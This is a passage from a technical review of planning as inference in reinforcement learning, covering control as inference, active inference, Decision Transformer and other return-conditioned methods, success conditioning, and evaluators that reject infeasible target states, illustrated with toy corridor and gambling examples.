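| Door open one time in ten | 0.0063 | 0.993 | 0.1 |
| Wall | 0.000045 | 0.063 | 0 |

After the division, the first two corridors give almost the same policy, so it is hard to tell from the policy alone that the agent's best chance of success is ten times lower in the second. The overall probability of success does differ, but it is calculated for an agent that chooses by tossing coins, so it is about 0.06 in a corridor where a competent agent always arrives. Levine's calculation similarly computes, at each state, the probability that the rest of the run succeeds under the prior policy, meaning the choices the model assumes before it takes the goal into account.

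The prior policy can also cause conditioning to rank actions in the wrong order. Suppose cell 1 of the open corridor has a lever that the agent can pull instead of making its first move, and that pulling it achieves the goal immediately with probability 0.2. If the agent instead steps right and then chooses each later move by coin toss, it reaches cell 5 with probability 0.125. Conditioning therefore gives the lever more weight, although an agent that steps right and keeps moving right is certain to reach cell 5. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* finds the same problem in decision transformers, which predict actions from a requested result, and adds that there may be no way to query the probability of reaching the goal.

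Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, separate these quantities. Averaging over evenly chosen actions gives the coin-tosser's chance of success. Planning instead takes the maximum over all policies, of the quantity

(1/λ) log E[exp(λ × total reward)],

where λ controls the appetite for risk. If success earns 0 and failure an infinite penalty, then at λ = 1 the exponential of this maximum is exactly the feasibility F defined for the corridor. In the lever example, it gives 1 for stepping right and 0.2 for the lever.

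For graded rewards, taking the maximum does not remove the optimism. At λ = 1, the gamble still scores higher than the safe action, log 0.240 against log 0.135. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues recover the ordinary mean reward only as λ approaches 0. The risk-seeking is harmless when the goal is truly all-or-nothing, since only the chance of success matters, but it is misleading when exp(r) is used to represent degrees of loss.

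Researchers have also used the term "planning as inference" for finding the single most probable successful run, or the best fixed list of actions. A fixed list can't react to events. If a coin toss after the first move decides whether the left or the right branch is open, a policy that checks which branch is open always gets through, but any fixed list fails half the time. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues conclude that the older types of inference are adequate only when the environment has little randomness.

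Exact planning takes too much computation when a state has many parts. In these cases, a relaxed calculation can give an upper bound on the best achievable score. If that bound is below a target score, no policy can reach the target, so the calculation has been suggested for algorithms that certify infeasibility.

### Preferences as predictions

An active inference agent scores each possible policy by its expected free energy, which is low if the policy is expected to lead to useful information and to outcomes favoured by the agent's prior preference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, write both approaches in one notation and compare their terms.

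| Term | Control as inference | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Expected reward, by way of the optimality variable | Expected log probability of the observations under the prior preference |
| Departure from the true dynamics | Drops out once the dynamics are fixed | No such term |
| Variety of actions | Rewards it, if the prior over actions is even | The same |
| Clarity of observations | Rewards states with precise sensor readings | No separate term |
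| Information gain | No such term | Rewards observations likely to shift beliefs about the state |

The comparison applies to agents that choose an action in each state. For a fixed plan, the term that measures the variety of actions disappears from both columns.

Millidge and colleagues write that active inference "loses a degree of freedom" by putting values into the model of the environment. Their example is a variant that writes the goal into the likelihood, the part of the model that relates states to sensor readings. If the likelihood is set to exp(r), the objective becomes identical to that of control as inference for an agent that sees the state directly. But because the goal replaces the sensor model, the variant cannot also represent a noisy sensor. Control as inference can represent both because it has a separate variable for the goal. In ordinary active inference, the goal instead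 replaces an unbiased prior over observations.

In return, active inference gains a term that rewards gaining information. In a T-shaped maze, for example, one arm holds cheese and a cue reveals which. If the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, a reliable cue brings an information gain of log 2, or 0.69, and active inference credits this gain to any policy that looks at the cue. According to Millidge and colleagues, control as inference explores only randomly, by varying its actions. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) also faults Levine's framing for a "clear and simple shortcoming", and begins its own account with Thompson sampling, a method that explores by acting on a guess drawn at random from the agent's current beliefs.

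The two approaches are more similar than they look in the table. Information gain equals the overall uncertainty of the agent's future observations minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the state. The second part is the clarity term, so both approaches reward clear observations. Active inference also rewards the overall spread of predicted observations. In *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) later traced exploration terms to a choice between "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. An agent with an evidence objective tries to make good outcomes likely, while one with a divergence objective tries to match a whole distribution of outcomes, which requires some spread.

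The spread changes which action the agent chooses in the gamble. Suppose that the prior preference for each outcome is proportional to exp(reward), and that the agent knows the odds and will see the result. The safe action scores −2, with no information gain because its outcome is certain. The gamble scores −2.4 plus an information gain of 0.50, or −1.90. An agent that minimises expected free energy therefore gambles, even though its model correctly puts the chance of winning at 0.2. It learns only whether it won, which is of no use in this problem.

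### Do wishes leak into beliefs?

A preference that looks like a prediction could do more damage if the agent used it to work out where it is. Suppose an agent in cell 3 took the preference from the corridor, 0.96 for cell 5 and 0.01 for each other cell, as its prior belief about its location. Its sensor reports the right cell 90% of the time, and its errors are spread equally over the other four cells. If the sensor reported cell 3, an agent with an even prior would be 90% sure that it was there, but this agent would be 71% sure that it had already reached cell 5 and would have no reason to move.

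Defenders of active inference reply that current versions preserve the philosophers' division between beliefs and desires. In *Active Inference*, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including the theory's founder, Karl Friston, treat beliefs as the probabilities an agent assigns to hidden states after seeing the evidence, and desires as its prior preferences over observations. An agent can thus assign a high probability to being in cell 3 while preferring cell 5, and the mismatch drives its choice of policy. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists would rather treat everything as one class of expectations.

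The formulas in two recent papers support treating an agent's preferences as separate from its predictive model. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) defines the agent's model of its environment without any preference. The preference enters later, in a risk term that measures how far the states predicted for a policy diverge from the preferred ones. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), the active inference agent's preference distribution is almost even over combinations of location and energy, with a low probability only for running out of energy. The agent updates its beliefs about food by the same rule as a rival agent with a different objective, which would be difficult if the preference were part of those beliefs.

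An active inference agent's beliefs about its own future actions depend on its preferences by design. Torresan and colleagues explain that the agent's prior probability for each policy comes from that policy's expected free energy, so the agent expects to do what serves its goals. Any forecast that averages over the agent's future actions reflects this expectation. Such a forecast is reasonable if the agent then acts accordingly, but it is a poor guide to what would happen under some other policy.

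The defenders' reply answers the worry about perception if designers build the agent this way, but it doesn't settle whether the agent chooses well. Wilson and colleagues say that active inference includes expected utility maximisation and that odd behavior comes from wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or a wrong model, never from the decision mechanism. In the gamble, the beliefs are right and the preferences follow the rewards, yet the agent takes the option with the lower mean reward. If those preferences count as unusual, the designer needs to know that preferences proportional to exp(reward) specify a goal other than reward.

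### What type of inference active inference performs

Adding a preference to a predictive model doesn't by itself turn inference into planning. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show that plain inference on a model with preferences produces the "optimistic inference" of the gamble. They prove that full planning with expected free energy requires two sets of corrections to the plain objective. The first, from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, makes the calculation choose a policy, and the second adds the rewards for information. Nuijten and colleagues also keep learning separate from planning by having their agents update their knowledge of the layout only from real observations, never from imagined ones.

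The planning correction is described as a penalty on plans that rely on luck. That description is accurate if the transition probabilities stay at their true values. If they can shift and λ = 1, the gamble still scores higher, as shown above, so the correction cannot replace Levine's repair.

Their experiments measured what each correction adds, over 1,000 episodes in each of three grid worlds with an unknown layout.

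- In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes that it senses poorly, and one action switches on accurate sensing for the rest of the run. The full method succeeded in 95.9% of episodes. Plain inference managed 51.9%, and adding only the planning correction 54.5%.
- In RockSample, the agent can check rocks before collecting them, and each check gives one noisy reading. The full method collected 98.7% of the good rocks. The other methods, including an earlier active inference planner that had matched it on Frozen Lake, collected none and walked to the exit.
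- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among hidden dangers with only vague local clues. The full method succeeded 40.7% of the time, the best alternative 24.0%, and plain inference 1.2%.

Seeking information clearly helped, but the comparison was limited to planners that held their beliefs about the layout fixed while planning. Such a planner can't foresee that checking a rock will lead to a better decision later, so it will check only if it gets a bonus for gaining information. A planner that worked out how its beliefs would change could value the check for the reward it leads to, but Nuijten and colleagues did not include one. The results therefore show that the bonus is a good substitute for foresight in these tasks, but not whether it works better than foresight.

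### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

A designer who writes a goal as a distribution also has to choose its shape. Torresan and colleagues tested this choice in a three-by-three grid with no obstacles. Agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, without knowing at first what their actions did. A hard preference put nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spread it according to distance from the goal. Agents either received one preference for the whole run or, with shaping, a different preference for each time step, which marked out a route through intermediate squares.

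The researchers trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes of five steps. Each agent considered 256 sequences of four moves, six of which reached the goal.

Agents with hard, shaped preferences did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth on. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer and still failed occasionally after learning. Without shaping, success fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents reaching the goal in most later episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft preferences were at the goal slightly more often (15% of the time) than those with hard preferences (14.2%). With ten agents of each kind, that difference is too small to support a general rule.

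Some agents succeeded even though they assigned higher probabilities to failing sequences than to successful ones. At each step, an agent added up the probabilities of all the sequences with a given move at that step, then took the move with the highest total. The six successful sequences consist only of moves right and down, so their combined probabilities could outweigh that of a more probable failing sequence.

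Shaping also had a drawback, since agents that followed a prescribed route learned less about how the grid worked. Agents without a prescribed route made more mistakes but found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they didn't test this.

Every goal in the experiment was feasible, but the risk term also shows what would happen if the goal were behind the corridor's wall. With the corridor preference used above, the risk is 4.6 whether the agent is certain to finish in cell 1, 2 or 3, so it has no reason to approach the wall. A policy that left it equally likely to finish in any of the three would have a lower risk, 3.5, because spreading the probability across these cells reduces the risk. If the designer put all the preference's probability on cell 5, every policy would have infinite risk. A soft preference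 based on distance would send the agent to cell 3, with the same benefits and dangers as the distance reward described earlier.

### Goal-models

In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), the researcher Richard Ngo proposes a looser version of the idea for intelligent agents in general. He suggests replacing utility functions with goal-models, which represent how the agent wants the world to be in the same format as its beliefs about how the world is. He took the idea from predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, and calls it "fairly inchoate", partly because he isn't sure what a world model is.

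Ngo sees two advantages in representing goals this way. First, an agent can compare a goal with a belief in the same format, so it makes sense to speak of the distance between them and of moving closer. Second, a goal-model can hold more detail than a utility function. Utility functions are "global but shallow" because they have to score every possible world and so tend to rely on simple features, whereas goal-models are "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of how the parts of a cathedral should fit together, yet be unable to say how much worse one flawed cathedral is than another, or what odds of the better one would justify a risk.

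An agent that can't rank imperfect outcomes has no guide when the ideal is out of reach, just as an architect who can't rank flawed cathedrals doesn't know which one to build if the money runs out. The shared format also doesn't determine how to measure distance from the ideal. Active inference supplies one measure, but it gave cells 1, 2 and 3 in the corridor the same score.

Ngo acknowledges that steering towards an ideal works best for an agent that is already close to it, like a rocket correcting its course towards a fixed target. A school student who wants to run a large company must first choose among plans by estimating how likely each is to succeed, and a picture of the desired outcome doesn't contain those estimates. Ngo also suggests that people make even these choices by steering, to maintain an identity such as "I'm successful", and that they avoid evidence against it.

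Others see this looking away as the reason to keep goals out of prediction altogether. They argue that a person should imagine possible futures without favouring the pleasant ones, and use goals only when choosing what to do now. People who refuse to imagine a bad outcome, or rate it improbable because they dislike it, end up unprepared for failures they could have foreseen. The evidence for this is informal observation of other people and oneself, not experiments. Levine's repair is consistent with this advice in the gamble. With the true odds fixed, the agent expects to lose four times in five and usually plays safe. When the goal was allowed to change the odds, the chance of losing in its model was one in six.

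## Systems asked for a result by conditioning on success

Control as inference conditions on success inside a model that the designer writes. Return-conditioned learning applies the same idea to recorded behaviour. A network learns which actions were taken in past runs that ended with a given total reward, and the user then requests a result by specifying a total. This method has no equivalent of the repair that holds the dynamics fixed in control as inference, so the network can learn to repeat actions that earned a high reward only by luck.

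### How a target return works

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known version, which uses the network design behind modern language models. It learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and cannot try anything out during training.

1. A program labels every step of every recorded run with the total reward from that step to the end of the run.
2. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the label, the current state and a stretch of earlier steps.
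3. At test time, the user supplies a target return and the starting state, and the network outputs an action.
4. The program subtracts the reward received from the target, feeds in the remainder with the new state, and repeats until the run ends.

An agent in the corridor gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 5 within four moves, and it tosses a coin to choose each move. In the open corridor, one in sixteen of its recorded runs has the label 1 at the start, and each of those runs consists of four moves right. A network trained on them and given a target of 1 walks straight to cell 5, although the recorded agent usually failed.

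No step of the procedure calculates the chance of obtaining the target. With the door that opens one time in ten, about one run in 160 has the label 1, and every such run contains the same four moves. When the network follows them, the door usually stays shut on the third move, leaving the agent in cell 3 with one move left. The target is still 1 because the agent has received no reward, but the agent can no longer reach it. With the wall, no run has the label 1, so a request for 1 produces whatever moves the network extrapolates.

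Chen and colleagues trained a variant that also predicts the return. In their test task, an agent must pick up a key in one room to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. The forecast changed with events such as picking up the key. But a forecast learned from recorded runs predicts how well the recorded agent would do. Random movement succeeded in 3.1% of runs, while a Decision Transformer trained on 10,000 random runs succeeded in 94.6%. An initial forecast of about 3% would therefore greatly understate what was feasible, even though it would be accurate for the random agent.

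### Targets compared with results

Chen and colleagues tested whether the system delivers what users request by varying the target return over a wide range in Atari video games and simulated walking robots. Target and achieved return were highly correlated in every task, and they matched almost perfectly in the game Pong and for two of the robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. In the game Seaquest, they also requested a higher score than the best recorded run had achieved, and concluded that the system can sometimes extrapolate beyond its data.

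On Seaquest, the Decision Transformer's average score was 2.5, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. Targets above the best recorded run could therefore still be far below the highest possible score. These tasks are also deterministic or nearly so, so a sequence of actions that worked once will usually work again.

### Good results that came from luck

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) designed a one-step gambling game in which that is no longer true. A safe action always pays 1. A mild gamble loses 2.5 on average but sometimes pays 1, and a worse gamble loses 5 on average. The recorded agent chose each action a third of the time. Among the runs that returned 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third took the mild gamble, which implies that the mild gamble pays 1 half the time and loses 6 on average otherwise.

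A network trained on these runs and asked for 1 reproduces those proportions. Its average return is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17,

even though the safe action would have delivered exactly what the user asked for.

More data can't fix this, because the network learns to estimate the fraction of runs returning 1 in which the agent gambled, and the true fraction is one-third. Extra runs only make the estimate more precise. The fraction would change, however, if the recorded agent had behaved differently. If it had taken the mild gamble nine times in ten and the safe action otherwise, gambles would make up 82% of the runs that returned 1, and the average return would fall to −1.86.

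The same failure appeared in larger tests. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the Decision Transformer won 57% of games at its best setting, and training on all five million frames instead of 5% of them made no difference. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly except for a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column, and half the recorded games came from an agent that piled its pieces there. Paster and colleagues report the Decision Transformer's best average result in this game as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table, where −1 is a loss and 1 is a win. Their method reached 0.99.

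They also prove that a network that has learned these proportions exactly will always obtain a target that occurs in the data if and only if knowing that a run reached the target gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. The mild gamble violates this condition, because knowing that the run returned 1 raises the chance of winning from a half to certainty.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the recorded runs into groups and labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own. One network assigns the groups, and a second is trained to predict the environment's next state from them. The first is trained to make those predictions worse while keeping each group informative about the actions taken. In the gambling game, grouping the runs by action gives labels of −5, −2.5 and 1, so a request for 1 selects only the safe action. The average return from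 past behaviour is much better evidence of feasibility than a single lucky return. However, ESPER depends on a reasonably accurate learned model of the environment, and its results can vary with the training settings and the groups it forms.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that ordinary return labels are enough under three conditions:

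- The environment is nearly deterministic, so each action has its usual result except with a small probability ε.
- From every starting state, the recorded behaviour reaches the target return with a probability of at least α.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

For a run of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most a constant multiple of εH²/α. If ε is 0 and the target equals the best achievable return, the method recovers the best policy. The guarantee is weaker for a rare target, because a larger share of the runs that reached it may have done so by luck.

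*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) summarises the result as requiring either a nearly deterministic environment or a target that matches what the best policy achieves. The gambling game shows that a matching target isn't enough by itself, because the best policy there always earns 1 and a request for 1 still produces gambles.

### Good results that nobody has yet combined

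Suppose a run has two stages, and at each stage a good action gives a reward of 1 and a bad action gives 0. Half of the recorded runs took the good action and then the bad one, and the other half did the reverse. Every run therefore had a total reward of 1, and both actions appear in the data at both stages. An agent asked for a total of 1 will get exactly 1. If it starts with the good action, the target for the remaining reward falls to 0, which the data pairs with the bad action. If it starts with the bad action, the target stays at 1 and the agent finishes with the good action.

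The best achievable return is 2, but no recorded run has that label because none happened to combine the two good actions. In the walled corridor, by contrast, the missing target is impossible. A user who refuses every target above the highest recorded return would here rule out some goals that the system could achieve.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, proved that the difficulty can arise even when the environment is deterministic and the data include every action in every state. For any return-conditioned method that uses only the current state and target, they construct a case where the achieved return falls at least 1/2 short of the best possible return. The proof relies on labels being sums of future rewards, which means two environments with different rewards can produce identical labelled data. A longer memory doesn't remove the problem, because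 a Decision Transformer with any memory length still has some probability of failing to combine runs.

Zhou and colleagues propose learning a model of the environment and a model of the recorded behaviour, then using both to simulate new runs. In the two-stage example, a quarter of the simulated runs would include both good actions and be labelled 2. Researchers can also use value-based methods, which estimate the expected future reward of each action. One such method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), lowers its estimates for actions that are rare in the data. It chose the safe action in the gambling game and won 70% of its games of 2048, compared with 81% for ESPER.

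Value-based methods also have a drawback. Zhou and colleagues describe a family of environments where a two-layer value network must grow in proportion to the number of states, while a return-conditioned network can stay the same size if the data contain an optimal run.

The remedies solve different problems:

| Remedy | Target outside the data | Target reached by luck | Target needs parts of several runs |
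|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same behaviour | Helps if such runs occur | No help | Helps only if a run happens to combine the parts |
| ESPER's average labels | Shows which averages past behaviour supports | Solves it if the groups are well learned | No help in a deterministic environment, where the labels are ordinary returns |
| Simulated runs | Extends the data where the learned model is accurate | No help, since simulated runs can be lucky too | Solves it if the learned model is accurate |
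| Value-based learning | Does not arise, since the user names no target | Averages over luck | Can combine the parts |

When a target lies outside the data because it is impossible, nothing in the table makes it achievable. Rawat notes that training does not constrain how the network responds to a requested return far above any in its data. A system could at least report that no recorded or simulated run supports the request, but the standard procedure does not include this step.

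### Success conditioning as cautious improvement

Developers of language models use a closely related method when they generate many answers, keep the ones that pass a check, and train the model on those. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) asks what problem such training solves if it doesn't find the best policy.

Russo assumes that a single policy π₀ produced all the runs, that each run ends in either success or failure, and that success has a positive probability from every state before the end. The transition probabilities stay fixed, but they may be random. Let V(s) be the chance that π₀ succeeds from state s, and Q(s, a) its chance after taking action a there. Copying the successful runs gives the policy

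π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s).

The theorem states that π₊ is the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. It achieves the largest improvement over π₀, estimated to first order, without moving further from π₀ than a set limit. The measure of distance, called χ² divergence, penalises policies heavily for making rare actions common. The limit comes from the data and depends on the action-influence I(s), which is the variance of Q(s, a) across the actions of π₀ divided by the square of its mean. Russo then shows that

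(V₊(s) − V(s)) / V(s) ≥ I(s) ≥ 0,

where V₊ is the chance of success under π₊. Exact success conditioning therefore never lowers the chance of success from any state, even in a random environment.

A policy can improve while still favouring the wrong action. In the open corridor, the lever works one time in five. A recorded agent that starts by pulling the lever or stepping right with equal probability, then tosses a coin for each later move, succeeds 16% of the time. After conditioning on success, the new policy pulls the lever 62% of the time, but when it steps right it keeps stepping right, so its overall success rate rises to 51%. A second round, using runs from the new policy, raises it to 81%. Russo's result implies that no round makes the policy worse. Whether repeated rounds reach the best policy is an open question, since progress could stall if the policy stops trying some actions.

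The gain can also be negligible. If an agent chooses with equal probability between two actions that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, one round raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which closes 1% of the gap to the better action. Developers can estimate the gain without new trials by measuring how far the policy moved. But as this example shows, a small movement doesn't mean that the policy is close to the best one.

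### Does the theorem answer the luck objection?

Russo attributes the earlier failures to a mismatch between the success criterion and the real objective. In the gambling game, the objective is a high average return, but the criterion is a return of exactly 1. To make them match, one would rescale every return to between 0 and 1 and count each run as a success with probability equal to its rescaled return.

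The guarantee holds under the matching criterion, but the improvement is modest. The recorded agent earns −2.17 on average. If the payouts ranged from −15 to 5, conditioning on the matching criterion would raise this to −1.69, while the mismatched request for exactly 1 gives −0.17. Another mismatched request, for a sum that only the worse gamble can pay, lowers the average to −5 because the agent then always takes that gamble.

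Russo's formula for mismatched criteria accounts for both outcomes. The first-order improvement at a state, relative to that from the matching criterion, is

√(Ĩ/I) × correlation,

where Ĩ is the action-influence under the substitute criterion, and the correlation measures how well the two criteria agree about which actions are better. A substitute that separates the actions more sharply can outperform the real objective, until the loss of agreement outweighs that advantage.

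Russo illustrates this with 100 actions that each give a reward between 0 and 1. One averages 0.9 with little variation, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often give rewards near 0 or 1. If success means a reward above 0.8, the good action succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so conditioning on success strongly favours the good action. If the threshold is 0.99, the good action succeeds about 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6%, so conditioning favours the volatile actions. Asking for a higher reward can therefore produce a worse policy, even though every action can occasionally achieve it.

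The theorem narrows the luck objection but doesn't refute it. It shows that the system will do no worse than the recorded behaviour when the criterion matches the objective and the conditioning is exact. Paster and colleagues question whether the system will deliver the return the user names, which the theorem doesn't establish. Russo notes that π₊ copies the actions of lucky runs but can't recreate their luck. The matching criterion also limits the user to asking for "success" rather than a particular return.

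The theorem does not cover infeasible goals. When the goal is behind the wall, no recorded run succeeds, and the formula for π₊ divides zero by zero. The same happens when a goal is feasible but π₀ never achieves it, so a developer who finds no successful runs can't tell from this alone whether the goal is feasible.

### What the target adds to imitation

If the recorded behaviour is already good, copying it may work about as well as requesting a return. Rawat tested this in a simulated shop that had 20 periods to sell 30 units of perishable stock. Demand was random, and its general level shifted between four regimes. Each method learned from 500 recorded runs, and Rawat averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

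| Method | Share of the best achievable return |
|---|---|
| Return-conditioned, small network | 97.0% |
| Plain imitation, no target | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| CQL | 92.6% |
| Fitted Q-iteration (value-based, without CQL's caution) | 24.7% |

The difference between the small return-conditioned network and plain imitation is within the statistical error. Randomness did little harm here, but this is weak evidence against the luck objection, because the recorded pricing rule already raised prices when demand was high. The table also shows only how much each method earned, not whether it earned the amount requested.

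In an earlier version of the experiment, the recorded shop charged the top price 85% of the time, whatever the demand. Plain imitation and both return-conditioned methods learned to charge the top price in every state and earned identical returns. In 2021, Chen and colleagues similarly found that on their robot tasks, a network that imitated the best 10% of the data scored 56.7 on average, against 56.1 for the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer did better than imitation in the Atari games, where good runs were scarce and it could also learn from mediocre ones.

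## Experiments with agents given unreachable target states

An agent that pursues target states often learns from past runs labeled with the states they reached, much as a return-conditioned system learns from runs labeled with the returns they earned. It has a goal-conditioned policy, and usually a value network that estimates how soon the agent will reach the target or how likely it is to do so. Training makes the policy more likely to choose actions that led to the target.

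An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so it almost always misses its target and gets no signal about what would have worked. Hindsight relabelling, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes use of these failures by changing the target afterwards. If a household robot sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall, the training program also stores the run as though the hall had been the goal, which gives the robot a successful example of reaching the hall.

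Hindsight can only use states the agent has visited as targets, so nearly all its examples have reachable targets. In the walled corridor, the agent records cells 1, 2 and 3, so hindsight never produces an example with cell 5 as the target. A network trained on this data might learn that the distance between two cells is the difference between their numbers. This rule is correct for every example in the data, but it wrongly puts cell 5 two moves from cell 3.

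Some programs choose the new target only from states that come later in the same run, so the agent always reaches it. Others choose it from anywhere in the run, which adds a few states that the agent has left and can't return to. The agent's failed attempts at its original targets are also evidence of which targets are unreachable, but a failure may only mean that the agent hasn't learned how to reach the target yet.

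### Targets that a planner invents

Agents can also set themselves impossible targets. Many planning agents include a generator, a network that proposes states to aim for on the way to the final goal. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when the generator proposes a state that the agent can never reach.

They define feasibility within a time limit τ as

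p(D_π(s, g) ≤ τ),

where D_π(s, g) is the number of steps an agent following policy π takes from state s to first reach target g. The definition used for the corridor took the best available policy, whereas this one takes the policy the agent actually follows. A target counts as feasible within τ steps if the probability is above zero.

Zhao and colleagues built a grid game, SwordShieldMonster, to produce two kinds of infeasible targets. The agent crosses a field of deadly lava, collects a sword and a shield, and then defeats a monster. The agent can't drop either item after picking it up.

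- **Nonexistent states** are not part of the game at all. The generator may draw an agent surrounded by lava on a map where no such spot exists, or a map with no agent on it.
- **Blocked states** exist, but the agent can't reach them from where it is. Once the agent has the sword, every state without the sword is blocked for the rest of the run.

Blocked states are easier to overlook because a picture of one doesn't show that it is unreachable. A target that is feasible at the start of a run can become infeasible ten steps later.

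Infeasible targets harm agents differently depending on how they plan. An agent that plans just before acting may head for a state it can't reach, or choose a route that depends on one. Other agents use the generator between decisions to train on imagined moves. These agents can never visit a nonexistent state, so experience never corrects the value they assign to it, and each imagined move into that state spreads the error to the values of real states.

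### A separate evaluator

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator as it is and add a second network, the evaluator, which estimates how far away each proposed target is. It learns from the agent's recorded moves. For a move from s to s′ and a target g, the training rule is

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g),

where D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ satisfies the target and infinite if the run ended at s′ without reaching it.

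If a target is reachable, some recorded moves arrive at it, where the remaining distance is zero, and these zeros anchor the other estimates. If it is unreachable, no move arrives, so the estimate keeps growing until it reaches a cap. In the walled corridor, a move right from cell 3 leaves the agent in cell 3, so its estimated distance to cell 5 rises from 2 to 3, then to 4, and so on. The program only has to check whether a given state satisfies a given target, so nobody has to label targets as feasible or infeasible.

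The evaluator outputs a histogram with a probability for each of 16 distances. The first τ probabilities add up to the feasibility within τ steps, so a single network covers every time limit below 16.

This rule corrects the corridor estimate only if the training data include cell 5 as a target. Zhao and colleagues therefore supplement ordinary hindsight with targets from the generator, which proposes nonexistent states and some blocked ones, and from earlier runs on the same map. Suppose the agent picked up the sword first in one run and the shield first in another. Pairing a sword-only state from the first run with a shield-only target from the second gives an example of a blocked state, since the agent can't put the sword down. Earlier runs can't supply nonexistent states, because no run contained one.

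In the standard mixture, half the targets came from the same run, a quarter from other runs and a quarter from the generator. Each example with a distant or impossible target leaves fewer for the nearby, reachable targets that matter most for planning.

### What changed with the evaluator

The main experiments added the evaluator to two existing planners, Skipper and LEAP. Skipper builds a graph of candidate states and plans a route through it. LEAP, which Nasiriany and colleagues introduced in *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), searches for a short chain of sub-goals to the final goal. For each of 20 repetitions, Zhao and colleagues trained agents on 50 maps and tested them on new maps with four densities of lava. Skipper trained for 1.5 million steps on 12-by-12 grids. LEAP failed so often at that size that its results in the sword game come from 8-by-8 grids.

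About 3% of the generator's proposals in Skipper were nonexistent states and about 5% were blocked. At these rates, if errors were independent, a chain of three sub-goals would contain at least one infeasible state 22% of the time. The planner's search can make this worse, because it favours short chains and an impossible shortcut makes a chain look shorter.

With the evaluator, Skipper's distance estimates had significantly smaller errors for both nonexistent and blocked targets. Skipper also chose infeasible sub-goals less often and did better on new maps. LEAP improved in the same ways. Its gain was larger in a simpler game where the agent starts with both items, so no state is ever blocked. Skipper was already good at that game without the evaluator, probably because its graph contains other routes when one target is impossible, whereas a single bad sub-goal makes a whole LEAP chain fail.

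The type of added example mostly had the expected effect. Skipper did best in the sword game with extra targets from other runs, which expose it to blocked states, and best in the simpler game with extra targets from the generator. LEAP was an exception, doing best in the sword game with generator targets. Zhao and colleagues think this is probably because they improved its estimates for *reachable* targets. Some of the benefit may therefore come from better distance estimates in general rather than from rejecting impossible targets.

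Zhao and colleagues also tested Dyna, a classic method that learns from imagined single moves. Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) had shown that Dyna improves if a perfect oracle removes imagined moves into impossible states. Zhao and colleagues replaced the oracle with their evaluator, which discarded an imagined next state if it estimated that the agent had less than a 5% chance of reaching that state in one step. Dyna's value estimates became more accurate and its performance improved in both games. But in a more random world, the same threshold would discard a real outcome that happens 4% of the time.

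### Targets that are sets of states

A target often covers several states, such as "anywhere next to the door". Zhao (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that removing the infeasible states from such a set does not change whether the set is feasible, so a set is infeasible only if every state in it is infeasible.

A generator can therefore include some impossible states in a target without making the target infeasible. But a verdict of "feasible" doesn't identify which state the agent can reach. For example, "cell 3 or cell 5" is feasible in the walled corridor, but a plan that requires the agent to be in cell 5 will still fail.

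Zhao tested the extension by counting a target as reached when the agent was within one step of it, which gives target sets of up to five states. The estimates moved towards the true values in both games, and the added examples reduced errors of every kind. The data came from agents moving at random, because agents that used these broader targets for planning didn't perform well enough. Zhao therefore tested the estimates but not whether they lead to better plans.

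### Goals that happen whatever the agent does

An evaluator of this kind would accept some goals that aren't worth pursuing. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of sunny weather, which is reachable but not controllable. By the definition used for the corridor, sunny weather could have high feasibility, because an agent following the best policy would often encounter it, as would an agent following any other policy.

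Their method starts from a long list of yes-or-no conditions, or proto-goals, such as "the word *water* appears on the screen". It removes a proto-goal if any of three things is true:

- The agent has never observed it.
- It seems unreachable from every state in a sample of the agent's experience.
- The agent can't control it.

To test whether the agent can control a condition, the program estimates how often the condition would occur under a policy that seeks it and under one that avoids it. If sunshine has a discounted probability of 0.6 under both policies, the difference is 0 and the program drops the goal. If the agent finds a key with probability 0.5 when seeking it and 0.05 when avoiding it, the difference is 0.45 and the program keeps the goal.

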